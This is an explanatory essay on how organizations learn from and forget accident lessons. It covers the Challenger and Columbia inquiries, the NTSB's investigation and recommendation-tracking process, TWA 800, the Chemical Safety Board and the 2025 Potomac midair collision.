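The two accidents also differed in the written warnings beforehand and in when NASA could have acted. Thiokol's engineers wrote increasingly anxious memos about the O-rings, one of which began "HELP!". The board found nothing comparable about the foam. In December 1982, Marshall had also put the booster joint in the most serious category of its list of critical parts, because a leak could destroy the shuttle. According to the board, NASA later moved the joint back to a lower category, but the Rogers Commission found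 that documents at Thiokol and Marshall had simply kept using the old label. Either way, some people at NASA knew, and had put in writing, that a leaking joint could kill a crew, whereas most of those who dealt with foam saw it as a maintenance problem. NASA could have saved Challenger by waiting for warmer weather. By the time anyone saw the foam strike Columbia, the damage was done, and pictures of it could have helped only if a repair or rescue was possible.

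### Did managers gamble?

The board disagreed with the simpler explanation that managers knew the danger and took the risk to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports that the Rogers Commission thought managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The board replied that someone playing Russian roulette understands that the next shot may be fatal, and that NASA's managers did not see the risk that way.

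NASA's response to other faults is the best evidence for the board's view. When inspectors found damaged wiring, or cracks in part of the shuttle's plumbing, managers stopped launches, sometimes for months. Managers willing to risk a crew's lives to meet a launch date would presumably have flown with those faults too. The official who approved the 1983 waiver for the booster joint testified that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the program. His testimony is weaker evidence, since he had a strong motive to say so after the accident.

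Normalization of deviance explains Columbia better than it explains the last months before Challenger. In July 1985 Boisjoly told his managers in writing that a crew could die, and in December one of his colleagues told others working on the seals that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem. During the argument over temperature, Mulloy complained that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April. He later said that people had quoted him out of context, but he was plainly thinking about the schedule.

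The two explanations also overlap, because a tight schedule left little time for tests, and without tests, managers could go on believing that the damage was harmless. Before Columbia, they were working toward a February 2004 launch of a section of the International Space Station, and delays over other faults had used up the spare time in the schedule. They spent the time they had on problems they already considered serious. Replacing a reckless manager would not have helped much, because the successor would have read the same reassuring analyses. The board held individuals accountable, but it warned that NASA could not solve its problems through resignations and transfers.

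### What became of the changes made after 1986

The Rogers Commission recommended changes to NASA's organization as well as to the booster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later traced what happened to those recommendations.

| Change recommended in 1986 | What had become of it by 2003 |
|---|---|
| A new or redesigned booster joint | NASA redesigned the joint before it flew again, and no booster destroyed another shuttle |
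| Independence: a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency | NASA set up the office but never gave it that authority |
| Reporting lines: a review of the program's structure, because project managers felt answerable mainly to their own centers | NASA moved shuttle management from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters, then moved it back in 1996; safety staff at each center still reported to its director |
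| Staffing: enough safety staff for proper oversight | NASA had cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors |
| Budget: a flight rate that matched resources | The program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the space station drove the launch schedule |

NASA historian John Uri has given a more favorable account of the safety reform. He told the Concord Monitor in January 2026 that after Challenger the agency had created a safety organization that was independent of the shuttle program and could stop a launch. He blamed later complacency for Columbia. His account partly agrees with the board's, since an office can be outside the program and still have little power over it. But the board examined the arrangements while they were in force, and it found that the office had lacked direct authority from the beginning.

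Most of the cuts came from decisions about money. After the Cold War ended, NASA could no longer justify its budget by competition with the Soviet Union, but it still wanted to build a space station. Its leaders tried to do more with less by moving work to contractors and reducing the staff who supervised them, just as NASA was coming to depend more on the contractors' judgment. People who needed the savings cut back the 1986 changes even though a published report gave the reasons for them, something like the explanatory note that Kletz wanted attached to every standard.

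A safeguard introduced after Challenger made the foam easier to ignore. NASA began sorting anomalies into "in-family" problems, which were within its experience, and "out-of-family" ones, which were not, so that engineers would concentrate on the unfamiliar. Foam had struck the shuttle so often that NASA treated it as in-family.

### Was it forgetting?

NASA still remembered Challenger as an event when it lost Columbia. It had a database of lessons, and business and engineering schools taught the launch decision as a case study. Outside committees in 1990 and 1999 had also repeated the Rogers Commission's criticism that NASA treated an experimental vehicle as if it were in routine service.

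An organization can only forget a lesson it once acted on, so NASA forgot only some of the lessons of Challenger. It strengthened its management structure and its oversight of contractors, then let both weaken, though its leaders may have remembered the reasons for the changes and decided that other things mattered more. NASA only partly learned the lesson about its headquarters safety office, because it never gave the office the authority that the commission asked for. Forgetting doesn't explain anything about the booster joint, because the new design protected crews whether or not anyone remembered Challenger.

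In the case of the foam, NASA failed to recall a lesson that had already been recorded. The Rogers Commission described in 1986 how NASA and Thiokol kept increasing the damage they would accept, and Vaughan named this pattern "normalization of deviance" seven years before Columbia. To use that knowledge, an engineer looking at a gouged tile had to recognize the same pattern as in the scorched O-rings, although the parts, materials and teams were different. Someone who remembered Challenger as an accident involving rubber seals in cold weather had no reason to make the connection.

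Success made the lessons of Challenger even harder to remember. NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight and Columbia, compared with 24 before Challenger, and in 2001 a senior official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The flight record alone could not justify that much confidence, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on every flight, a shuttle program has a 42% chance of completing 87 flights without one.

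People can remember an accident and still fail to recognize the same pattern in a different part of the machine. One agency's history is not enough to establish how common this is, especially when its two accidents became famous because they were alike. It also doesn't establish that better recall would have saved Columbia, because the engineers who did worry about the wing could not get the pictures they wanted.

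The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the energy NASA brought to safety after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time", so it recommended changes to the organization itself. SpacePolicyOnline's *Continued Vigilance Urged on 20th Anniversary of Space Shuttle Columbia Tragedy* (2023) reports that NASA's associate administrator, Bob Cabana, used the agency's Day of Remembrance that year to warn staff about the normalization of deviance. He was willing to bet that half of them had joined since the last shuttle flew.

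## How does a standing investigation board preserve what happened?

The Rogers Commission took four months to explain the loss of Challenger, then disbanded. It had asked NASA to report on its own progress after a year. A permanent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates airliner crashes in the United States. Its investigators keep working on a case after explaining the accident, and their successors may still be writing to the regulator about it a decade later.

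### Independence without the power to make rules

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. This was awkward because investigators often have to ask whether the regulator helped cause a crash, perhaps by approving a bad design or overlooking poor maintenance. In 1974 Congress took the board out of the department. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, lawmakers reasoned that only an agency separate from all the others could do the job properly.

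The U.S. Code's *General organization* section gives the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have technical expertise in fields such as safety engineering. The president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the law doesn't list unwelcome findings as a reason. That protection may be weaker than it looks. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term was over, and he sued. Empty seats can also stop the board from working, because it needs three members for a quorum. It had four in the spring of 2026, and the NTSB announced that one of them, Michael Graham, would retire on October 2 (NTSB, 2026).

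Investigators can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country, and a court can punish people who refuse. But investigators cannot order anyone to change anything. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients that the agency can only recommend changes and press for them. If a change needs a new rule, the FAA has to write it, which means weighing the costs and taking public comment. One argument for this division is that a board with the power to make rules would end up investigating accidents that its own rules had failed to prevent. The division also leaves the board free to ask for what it thinks is safest, even if the regulator considers it too expensive.

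The U.S. Code also bars lawyers from using any part of a board report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. Without this bar, companies would have a strong reason to dispute every sentence of a report. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the board's report, which contains its conclusions, from the investigators' factual report. Courts may admit the factual report, so people who talk to investigators are only partly protected.

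Most other countries have accepted the same principle through Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Governments must keep their investigators independent of the aviation regulator. A country that receives a safety recommendation from another has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. Countries can declare that they depart from parts of the annex. In some countries, including France, judges or prosecutors run a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation.

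### From the crash site to the probable cause

NTSB specialists take turns being on call around the clock for the agency's Go Team. As the NTSB describes it, an investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each specialist covers one subject, such as engines, weather, air traffic control or the crew's recent sleep and training. They set up a command post near the wreck, often in a hotel, and meet every evening to compare progress.

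If a board member travels with the investigators, staff elsewhere in the agency write a "rapid report" of one or two pages that summarizes similar crashes, the board's earlier investigations and any relevant recommendations. They wrote 11 in 2025. This makes looking up the past a routine part of responding to a major crash, which avoids the kind of forgetting that was behind ICI's 1967 fire.

With about 400 employees, the NTSB cannot investigate a large crash alone. NTSB's *The Party System* explains how the agency brings in outsiders, called parties, with knowledge the investigation needs. The FAA is a party by law, and the others usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. A major case can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. They all report to the NTSB, which does not accept lawyers or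 anyone else in a litigation role.

Each group of specialists writes a factual report, and the parties in the group check it for accuracy. The NTSB then puts it in a public file called the docket. The parties have no role in the analysis, but they can submit their own explanations of the accident and proposed recommendations, which also go into the docket. This makes the docket a fuller record than a final report alone. Years later, an engineer can compare what the manufacturer or the pilots' union believed had happened with the evidence.

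In some cases the board holds a public hearing, where witnesses testify under oath. Only the NTSB and the parties may ask questions, and nobody may ask about legal liability. The staff then analyze the evidence and draft a report with a probable cause, the agency's formal finding of why the accident happened. In major cases the members debate the draft and vote on it at a public meeting, where neither the parties nor the victims' families may address them. Office directors approve the rest. Of the 1,436 reports the NTSB adopted in 2025, only 18 went to the members. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for an investigation.

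The board can issue recommendations at any stage. After the Washington collision of January 2025, it issued two urgent ones within six weeks, long before its final report. Most are fairly narrow. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, because part of the mechanism that adjusted the tail had come unscrewed. A small lock ring that should have held it was missing. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer responded by clarifying the assembly instructions and rewriting the maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair the part or take it apart. The board closed the recommendations in April 2026, three and a half years after the crash.

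### How the board keeps track

The board asks for a reply to each recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if it is urgent, and for an update at least once a year while the recommendation stays open. For the transportation secretary the 90 days are a legal deadline. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the secretary must also state whether the department will adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse. After each reply the board gives the recommendation a status. These are the main ones in NTSB's *Status Explanation*:

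| Status | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | It has just issued the recommendation |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient has a plan that would satisfy the recommendation once carried out |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board is still pressing |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has made the change; separate labels cover an equally good alternative and action beyond what the board asked for |
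| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient has refused, missed the board's time limits or never replied, and the board has stopped pressing |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the board that the change would not work or was unnecessary |
| Closed, No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken it, for example because the company has gone out of business |
| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation covers the same ground |

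Of the statuses the NTSB gives its recommendations, "Open, Unacceptable Response" does the most to prevent forgetting, because it keeps a disagreement on the public record and leaves someone at the NTSB with the job of writing to the recipient again the next year. Some forgetting is useful, and the board can drop a recommendation that no longer makes sense. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the chairman must review all open recommendations at least every five years and decide whether to update, close or reissue each one.

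The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. Aviation International News' *NTSB* (2007) also gave 82%, but as a share of all the recommendations the board had issued. The number of open recommendations had just fallen to 989, the first time it had been below 1,000 since 1975. By September 30, 2025, it was 1,143, including 454 on highways and 300 on aviation, according to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

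An acceptance rate of 82% is good for an agency that cannot compel anyone, but it is a poor measure of how much safer travel has become. A new page in a manual counts the same as a device that airlines must fit to thousands of jets, and a change that took 12 years counts the same as one that took six months. The rate also doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented, or how many of the changes the recipients would have made anyway.

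The overall rate also varies widely between recipients. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, but for the FAA alone the counts were 9 and 6. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to federal transportation agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response, including 62 to the highway safety regulator and 60 to the FAA. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly 25% of all recommendations sent to the FAA since 2000 had ended as unacceptable or superseded, though that figure includes recommendations the board had simply replaced. Regulators may do worse than manufacturers partly because they usually have to justify a rule that a whole industry will pay for, while a manufacturer can often rewrite its own manual.

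NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* explains that everything the board has recommended since 1967 is in a public search tool called CAROL. Outside the agency, CAROL, like any other lesson library, helps only the people who think to search it. Warren Randolph, acting head of the NTSB's aviation office, told business aviation operators they could feed the board's reports, dockets and recommendations into their own safety systems if the board published them promptly, according to Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

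### TWA 800, from the seabed to the training hangar

TWA 800 blew up on the evening of July 17, 1996, about 12 minutes after leaving New York for Paris. Witnesses reported a streak of light, and the FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile. Meanwhile, divers and trawlers brought up more than 95% of the airplane over about ten months. In a hangar on Long Island, investigators hung the pieces on a steel frame to rebuild 93 feet of the fuselage, including the area around the center fuel tank.

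The rebuilt section helped investigators work out the order in which the airplane broke apart. They knew where each piece had lain on the seabed, and the pieces that fell first lay closest to New York. By combining these locations with the direction of the tears in the metal, they traced the breakup back to the center tank, where an internal wall had broken loose and swung forward into the front wall. They found none of the damage that a bomb or missile would have left.

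The tank had been almost empty, with about 50 gallons of fuel in it. Air-conditioning units underneath had run for more than two hours on the ground and warmed the fuel, filling the tank with explosive vapor. In August 2000 the board named the ignition of this vapor as the probable cause. It never established for certain what ignited the vapor, but the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage in through the fuel gauge's wires.

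In December 1996, five months after the crash and before its final report, the board recommended that the FAA require ways to keep explosive vapor out of fuel tanks, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen. The FAA had always relied on keeping sparks out. The board argued that nobody could be sure of finding every possible source of a spark, and the uncertainty about what ignited TWA 800's tank supported this argument. But an industry advisory group concluded in 1998 that nitrogen systems would cost too much, and in 2001 the FAA ordered manufacturers to search their designs again for ignition sources. That March, the center tank of a Boeing 737 parked in Bangkok also exploded, killing a flight attendant.

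The recommendation stayed open, and the board kept it on its list of most wanted improvements. In the early 2000s, FAA engineers made the change affordable by building a simpler system, which passed air from the engines through a membrane to remove much of the oxygen. In July 2008, twelve years after the crash, the FAA issued a rule that required protection on new airliners and gave airlines about nine years to retrofit most existing passenger jets. Transportation Secretary Mary Peters announced the rule in front of the rebuilt wreckage of TWA 800.

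It is hard to say how much of this the board achieved. The Bangkok explosion strengthened its case, and the FAA's engineers solved the problem of cost. But if the recommendation had lapsed in 1998, when the experts thought it too expensive, there would have been less pressure to find a cheaper method. A temporary commission that disbanded after its report could not have renewed the request when the technology improved.

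The board also used the rebuilt airplane to teach investigators how to interpret wreckage. In 2003 it moved the airplane to a training center in Ashburn, Virginia, having agreed with the victims' families never to exhibit it publicly, and investigators trained on it for nearly 20 years. The accident report presents the board's conclusions, with photographs selected to explain them. In the hangar, trainees could follow a tear from one panel to the next, notice where the soot stopped, and work out whether the fire had come before or after the metal broke. They could also look for the kind of hole a missile would have made, and learn how much of a fuselage has to be present before the absence of a hole counts as evidence. They could then compare their conclusions with the board's, a kind of practice in judgment that people rarely get from a written report. The benefit is plausible but unproven,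 because no published study compares investigators who trained on the wreck with others who did not.

In February 2021 the NTSB announced it would retire the airplane. The lease on the building was running out, and the agency said drones and three-dimensional scanning had made such a large reconstruction less relevant to its courses. Training on it stopped that July. Technicians scanned the fuselage with lasers, and contractors then took it apart and destroyed it. The scan records the wreck's shape, but investigators can no longer cut new samples or retest a doubtful fracture. The training center closed in 2023. According to the NTSB, this left the agency without a place to examine very large wreckage, and a new building in Maryland has only begun to meet that need.

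### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress copied much of this design for chemical accidents. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, passed after Bhopal and several explosions at American plants, authorized the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The CSB began work in 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. It investigates chemical releases from industrial sites that kill or seriously injure people or cause heavy damage. It also has five seats with five-year terms and can't fine anyone or write rules, and courts can't use its conclusions in suits for damages.

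The CSB is far smaller than the NTSB, with a few dozen employees. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal 2026, though the president has proposed no funding for 2027. The CSB picks a handful of serious cases a year, whereas the NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country.

Like the NTSB, the CSB publishes its recommendations in a database that marks them as open or closed, but it allows more time for replies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department have 180 days to respond. According to J. J. Keller, a firm that sells compliance guidance, the CSB classes a recommendation as unacceptable if it has received no response after 270 days.

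Lessons are harder to pass on in the chemical industry than in aviation. A fault in one Boeing 747 probably exists in hundreds of others, and the FAA knows who owns them. Refineries differ from one another, so no regulator can order the same repair at all of them. The CSB therefore often writes to the bodies that publish industry standards. The 15 people killed at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 were in or near temporary trailers that stood too close to the process equipment. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute for a standard on where companies may put such trailers, and the institute published one in 2007.

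The CSB's best-known products are its videos. They use computer animation to show, step by step, what happened inside the pipes and vessels, while a narrator explains which decisions led to the accident. Anyone can watch them free online. A shift supervisor can show one to a crew as quickly as they could find the relevant page of a long report, and workers can come across one without having heard of the accident. The CSB can easily count views, but view counts don't show whether anyone who watched went on to isolate a pipe properly.

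### Permanent boards and one-off commissions

Governments still appoint special commissions after some disasters, as they did for Challenger and Columbia. A permanent board can start faster because it already has staff, legal powers and procedures. It also set those procedures before anyone knew whose conduct it would investigate. The people who choose a commission's members may have an interest in the result. NASA's administrator appointed the first members of the Columbia board, and its charter had to be revised to make the board more independent of the agency.

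Standing and temporary boards differ most in what happens after the report. The Columbia board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which it wanted NASA to carry out before the shuttle flew again. Its members were returning to their own jobs, so NASA set up another temporary group to check its progress. In 2005 that group found that NASA had not fully met three of the 15, and then it disbanded too. After the commission on the September 11 attacks closed in 2004, its former members raised private money to keep checking the government's progress. They published grades in December 2005 and then stopped. Both follow-ups were serious work, but they ended within three years of the original report, while the fuel-tank rule took twelve years.

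A commission has advantages that a permanent board can't easily match. Its members have no earlier recommendations to defend. When a standing board investigates an accident that resembles an old one, it may have to ask whether it misread the first case or accepted a weak remedy, and the people answering may be the ones who handled that case. A commission can also recruit experts suited to the accident. The Rogers Commission had astronauts and a physicist, and the Columbia board brought in Diane Vaughan, a sociologist of spaceflight. Few standing agencies would employ such a specialist permanently. Commissions also tend to look further up the hierarchy. The Columbia board traced the accident to budget decisions by Congress and the White House, which would be a delicate subject for an agency that depends on them for annual funding.

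A permanent board also depends on long relationships with the companies it investigates. It needs the manufacturer's engineers as parties to the investigation, and they know things the company would prefer not to publish. In 1999, three years into the TWA 800 investigation, Boeing gave the NTSB a study it had made for the Air Force in 1980 about heat in the center tanks of military 747s. Boeing said the staff working on the crash had not known about it. If so, Boeing had forgotten what it knew in the same way ICI had, and the investigators lacked the study because the party system made them rely on Boeing's staff.

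A permanent board can still lose the people who remember its investigations. At the end of fiscal 2025 the NTSB had 416 employees, fewer than the 445 Congress had told it to have. About 25% could retire within a year and about 40% within five. Their successors would inherit the dockets and the list of open recommendations, which is more than a disbanded commission leaves to anyone, but they wouldn't remember why the board rejected other explanations. An agency can also lose everyone at once if the government shuts it down or dismisses its members, as it did with the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025.

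Federal law already allows a mix of standing and temporary boards. If an air accident raises a substantial question of public safety, the NTSB can set up a special board of inquiry with one NTSB member, who chairs it, and two outsiders whom the president appoints. The outsiders must have relevant training and no financial interest in any aviation company involved. The special board has all the NTSB's powers, and after the outsiders leave, the agency's staff remain to follow up on the recommendations.

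## Why do accidents recur after a board has explained them?

The NTSB can repeat a recommendation for decades, but the FAA can keep declining it. The collision near Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people, followed years of such refusals. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations among the causes. The refusals only partly explain the collision, because some of the people involved also lacked facts they needed, and the FAA had not analyzed its years of records of close encounters.

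### The collision

American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was approaching runway 1 from the south. The controller wanted more space between arrivals so that waiting airplanes could take off, and asked the pilots to circle and land on runway 33 instead. The approach to runway 33 crosses the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk was flying south on Helicopter Route 4, which ran underneath that approach along the river's east bank.

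Helicopters on the route were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted toward the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. He told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was still 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of several sets of lights in the dark. The Army instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for watching another aircraft and keeping clear of it. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. In the last 20 seconds the controller told the crew to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a radio switch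 for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

### What people did not know

Aircraft near busy airports generally have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The Army had an exemption from the ADS-B Out requirement, but the NTSB found that the Black Hawk's transponder was switched on and failed to broadcast because somebody had set it up wrongly at installation. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) instead attributes the lack of ADS-B Out to security concerns. A working broadcast would not have helped the jet's pilots, who had no ADS-B In to receive it.

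According to the NTSB, the crew was flying above the altitude limit because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far off an altimeter could be and still pass inspection. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed also wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's altitude limit kept them clear of airliners. The police and medical helicopter operators using the same routes did not believe this about Route 4, and their procedures generally prohibited flying beneath an airplane on final approach.

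### What the FAA had recorded but not analyzed

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. Not all of these were near misses, because the count comes from radar and includes many cases in which the pilots could see each other and passed as they intended. But in 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, which left little room for a mistake.

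According to the NTSB, the FAA did not routinely add up such encounters. An automated system picked out the riskiest ones, and reviewers examined them one at a time, as engineers had examined damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident.

Analysts did look at one kind of alert, but it did not cover the most dangerous place. An airliner's collision-warning system first alerts pilots to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots near Reagan National received these instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which made the airport look safer than average. But the system does not issue them below about 900 feet, and a jet crossing Route 4 on its way to runway 33 was lower than that. The traffic alerts do sound at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save them. A data program that the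 FAA shares with airlines had identified some risk near two bridges, but it could not detect these conflicts closer to the runway.

The Army had even less information, although military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes in the 13 months before the crash. Its database contained no near misses around the airport. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety, and an Army official testified that the Pentagon had declined to pay for this. FAA tracking data from the same 13 months covered 523 flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened. Of these, 260 went above the altitude limit at least once. If anyone had sent the Army that figure, the Army would have had good reason to check its altimeters and training.

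Outside evaluators had also observed the tower, and in November 2024 they noted a few occasions when a controller told an airliner's crew that a helicopter had their plane in sight before the helicopter's crew had reported seeing it. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic warning before he had spotted the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB called these habits normalization of deviance, because visual separation had become the usual way to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

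### What the FAA had declined to do

The helicopter chart resulted from a near miss in the 1980s, when controllers at the airport cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time on crossing paths. The jet's captain braked and stopped about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB asked for a chart of helicopter routes around Washington, and the FAA published one in February 1986. The FAA made no significant change to the layout of the routes before the 2025 collision. Its managers were supposed to review the chart every year, but the agency could not give investigators a record of any review.

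In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided where the 2025 accident later happened. A working group of tower controllers proposed moving that part of Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member did not know of any reply, while another remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB found no written record of the proposal or a reply. An NTSB recommendation gets a number, a status and a yearly reminder, but this proposal depended on the memories of the people who had made it.

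The controllers tried a smaller step after a review that began in 2021. They asked for three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to mark places with a higher risk of collision, including where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. They sent this request along with changes to the boundaries of helicopter zones, which were meant to reduce noise. The FAA's charting office changed the boundaries but left out the hotspots, because the agency used that term for hazards on the ground and the chart's specification did not include hotspots.

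The NTSB had also warned for years about the limits of "see and avoid", the principle that pilots should watch for other aircraft and avoid them. It cited those limits after two collisions in the summer of 2015, one between a fighter jet and a small plane in South Carolina and the other between two aircraft near San Diego. In 2016 it asked the FAA, and three companies that run control towers under contract, to use both accidents in training controllers. The companies did so, but the FAA replied in 2022 that it saw more benefit in reinforcing best practices and did not intend to use the accidents as examples. It pointed to its course on "threat and error management", but after the 2025 collision none of the controllers at Reagan National recognized the term.

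The longest disagreement was over ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions that others broadcast. In 2007 the FAA proposed requiring aircraft to broadcast their positions but not to carry receivers, which it did not consider necessary for safety. The NTSB objected in February 2008 that receivers would make an "immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. Congress agreed in 2012 and told the FAA to start writing a rule for aircraft at congested airports. The FAA planned to finish it in 2022, but Congress repealed the instruction in 2018, before the agency had issued anything. In 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska, the NTSB asked for ADS-B In on air-tour and charter aircraft. The FAA answered that its existing rules were adequate. It repeated this on November 6, 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision.

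| Proposal | Reason for declining it | After the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Move Route 4 away from runway 33 (from 2013) | Security or continuity of government, as one controller remembered it | The FAA removed that stretch from its charts within seven weeks |
| Mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart | The term and the chart specification did not allow it | The FAA added "cautionary areas" to the chart |
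| Reduce the number of arrivals per hour (2023) | Managers did not pass it up because it was "too political" | The FAA temporarily adjusted the arrival rate |
| Teach controllers about the 2015 collisions | General best practices would do more good | The NTSB asked for yearly instructor-led training in managing threats and errors |
| Require ADS-B In on air-tour and charter aircraft (2021) | Existing rules were adequate | An FAA official testified in favor of a much broader requirement |

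### Were the reasons good ones?

The FAA probably rejected other proposals in those years besides the controllers'. Most rejected ideas never come up in an accident report, so a list that starts from a crash makes the officials who turned proposals down look worse than they may have been, though their reasons should still be tested.

Security is the hardest reason to judge because it comes from one person's recollection. Some helicopter flights near the capital may well have been essential. But after the crash, the FAA protected those flights without keeping the route open to everyone. It stopped airplanes from using runway 33 and another runway while certain helicopters passed. If that was possible in March 2025, someone could at least have studied it in 2013.

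Efficiency is a better argument because it involves a competing risk. Without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep helicopters and airliners at least 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart. They would often have had to make helicopters wait and send airliners around for another approach, which would have added to their workload in crowded airspace. This is a fair objection to ending visual separation everywhere around the airport, but a much weaker one to closing one part of Route 4 while airplanes were landing on runway 33. In the years for which the FAA supplied figures, only about 7% of the airplanes landing toward the north used that runway. Army pilots said controllers often made them hold for such landings, but the battalion had no written procedure for it. A written rule would still have had a drawback, since controllers used runway 33 most when they were already busy.

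The NTSB does not mention a cost estimate in its account of the FAA's letters on ADS-B In. But cost is often an obstacle to equipment rules, and rare accidents are hard to include in a cost-benefit analysis. To use invented figures, suppose analysts value each death prevented at $10 million and expect one collision like this every 25 years. Preventing it would be worth $670 million, or about $27 million a year, which is less than the cost of equipment at $50 million a year. If the collision were likely every ten years, the benefit would rise to $67 million a year and exceed the cost of the same equipment. There are too few past accidents to give a reliable rate. Data on close encounters could have improved the estimate, but the FAA was not adding them up, and this failure to analyze the hazard made it easier to decline the remedy.

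It is also doubtful that accepting every recommendation would have saved Flight 5342. The 2021 requests for ADS-B In covered air tours and charters, but this was a scheduled airline flight. The rule that Congress ordered in 2012 might have covered it, but airlines would probably have had several years to comply after 2022. *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (UA.News, 2026), which summarizes an AeroTime article, reports that in simulations ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of the actual 19. But the helicopter's pilots already had tablets that showed nearby traffic and could have sounded an alert 48 seconds before impact. Army crews did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the sound. Moving the route would have protected both crews without requiring them to notice anything.

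### What the FAA and Congress have done since

The FAA acted quickly on the route. It restricted the airspace immediately after the crash and took the dangerous part of Route 4 off its charts on March 14, 2025, three days after the NTSB's urgent recommendations. By January 2026 it had removed Routes 4 and 6 completely and created a new path with a defined width. It was slower to examine the rest of the problem. Its first national study of helicopter routes, in April 2025, left out Reagan National, which was to be reviewed separately. When the NTSB issued its final report, it did not know whether that review had been finished. The FAA completed an audit of helicopter charts nationwide in November 2025 and planned to finish the updates by October 29, 2026.

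The final report contained 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Congress has focused mostly on ADS-B In. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In on civilian and military aircraft and limit when military aircraft can fly without broadcasting their position. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2025, with the Pentagon's support.

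The Pentagon withdrew its support for the ROTOR Act just before the House voted in February 2026. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports that the Pentagon said the bill would create "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". House leaders had put the bill on a fast track that required a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short, 264 to 133. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports that Representative Sam Graves objected to a mandate that tied aviation to one technology. Opponents also pointed out that the bill dealt with only one of the NTSB's major recommendations.

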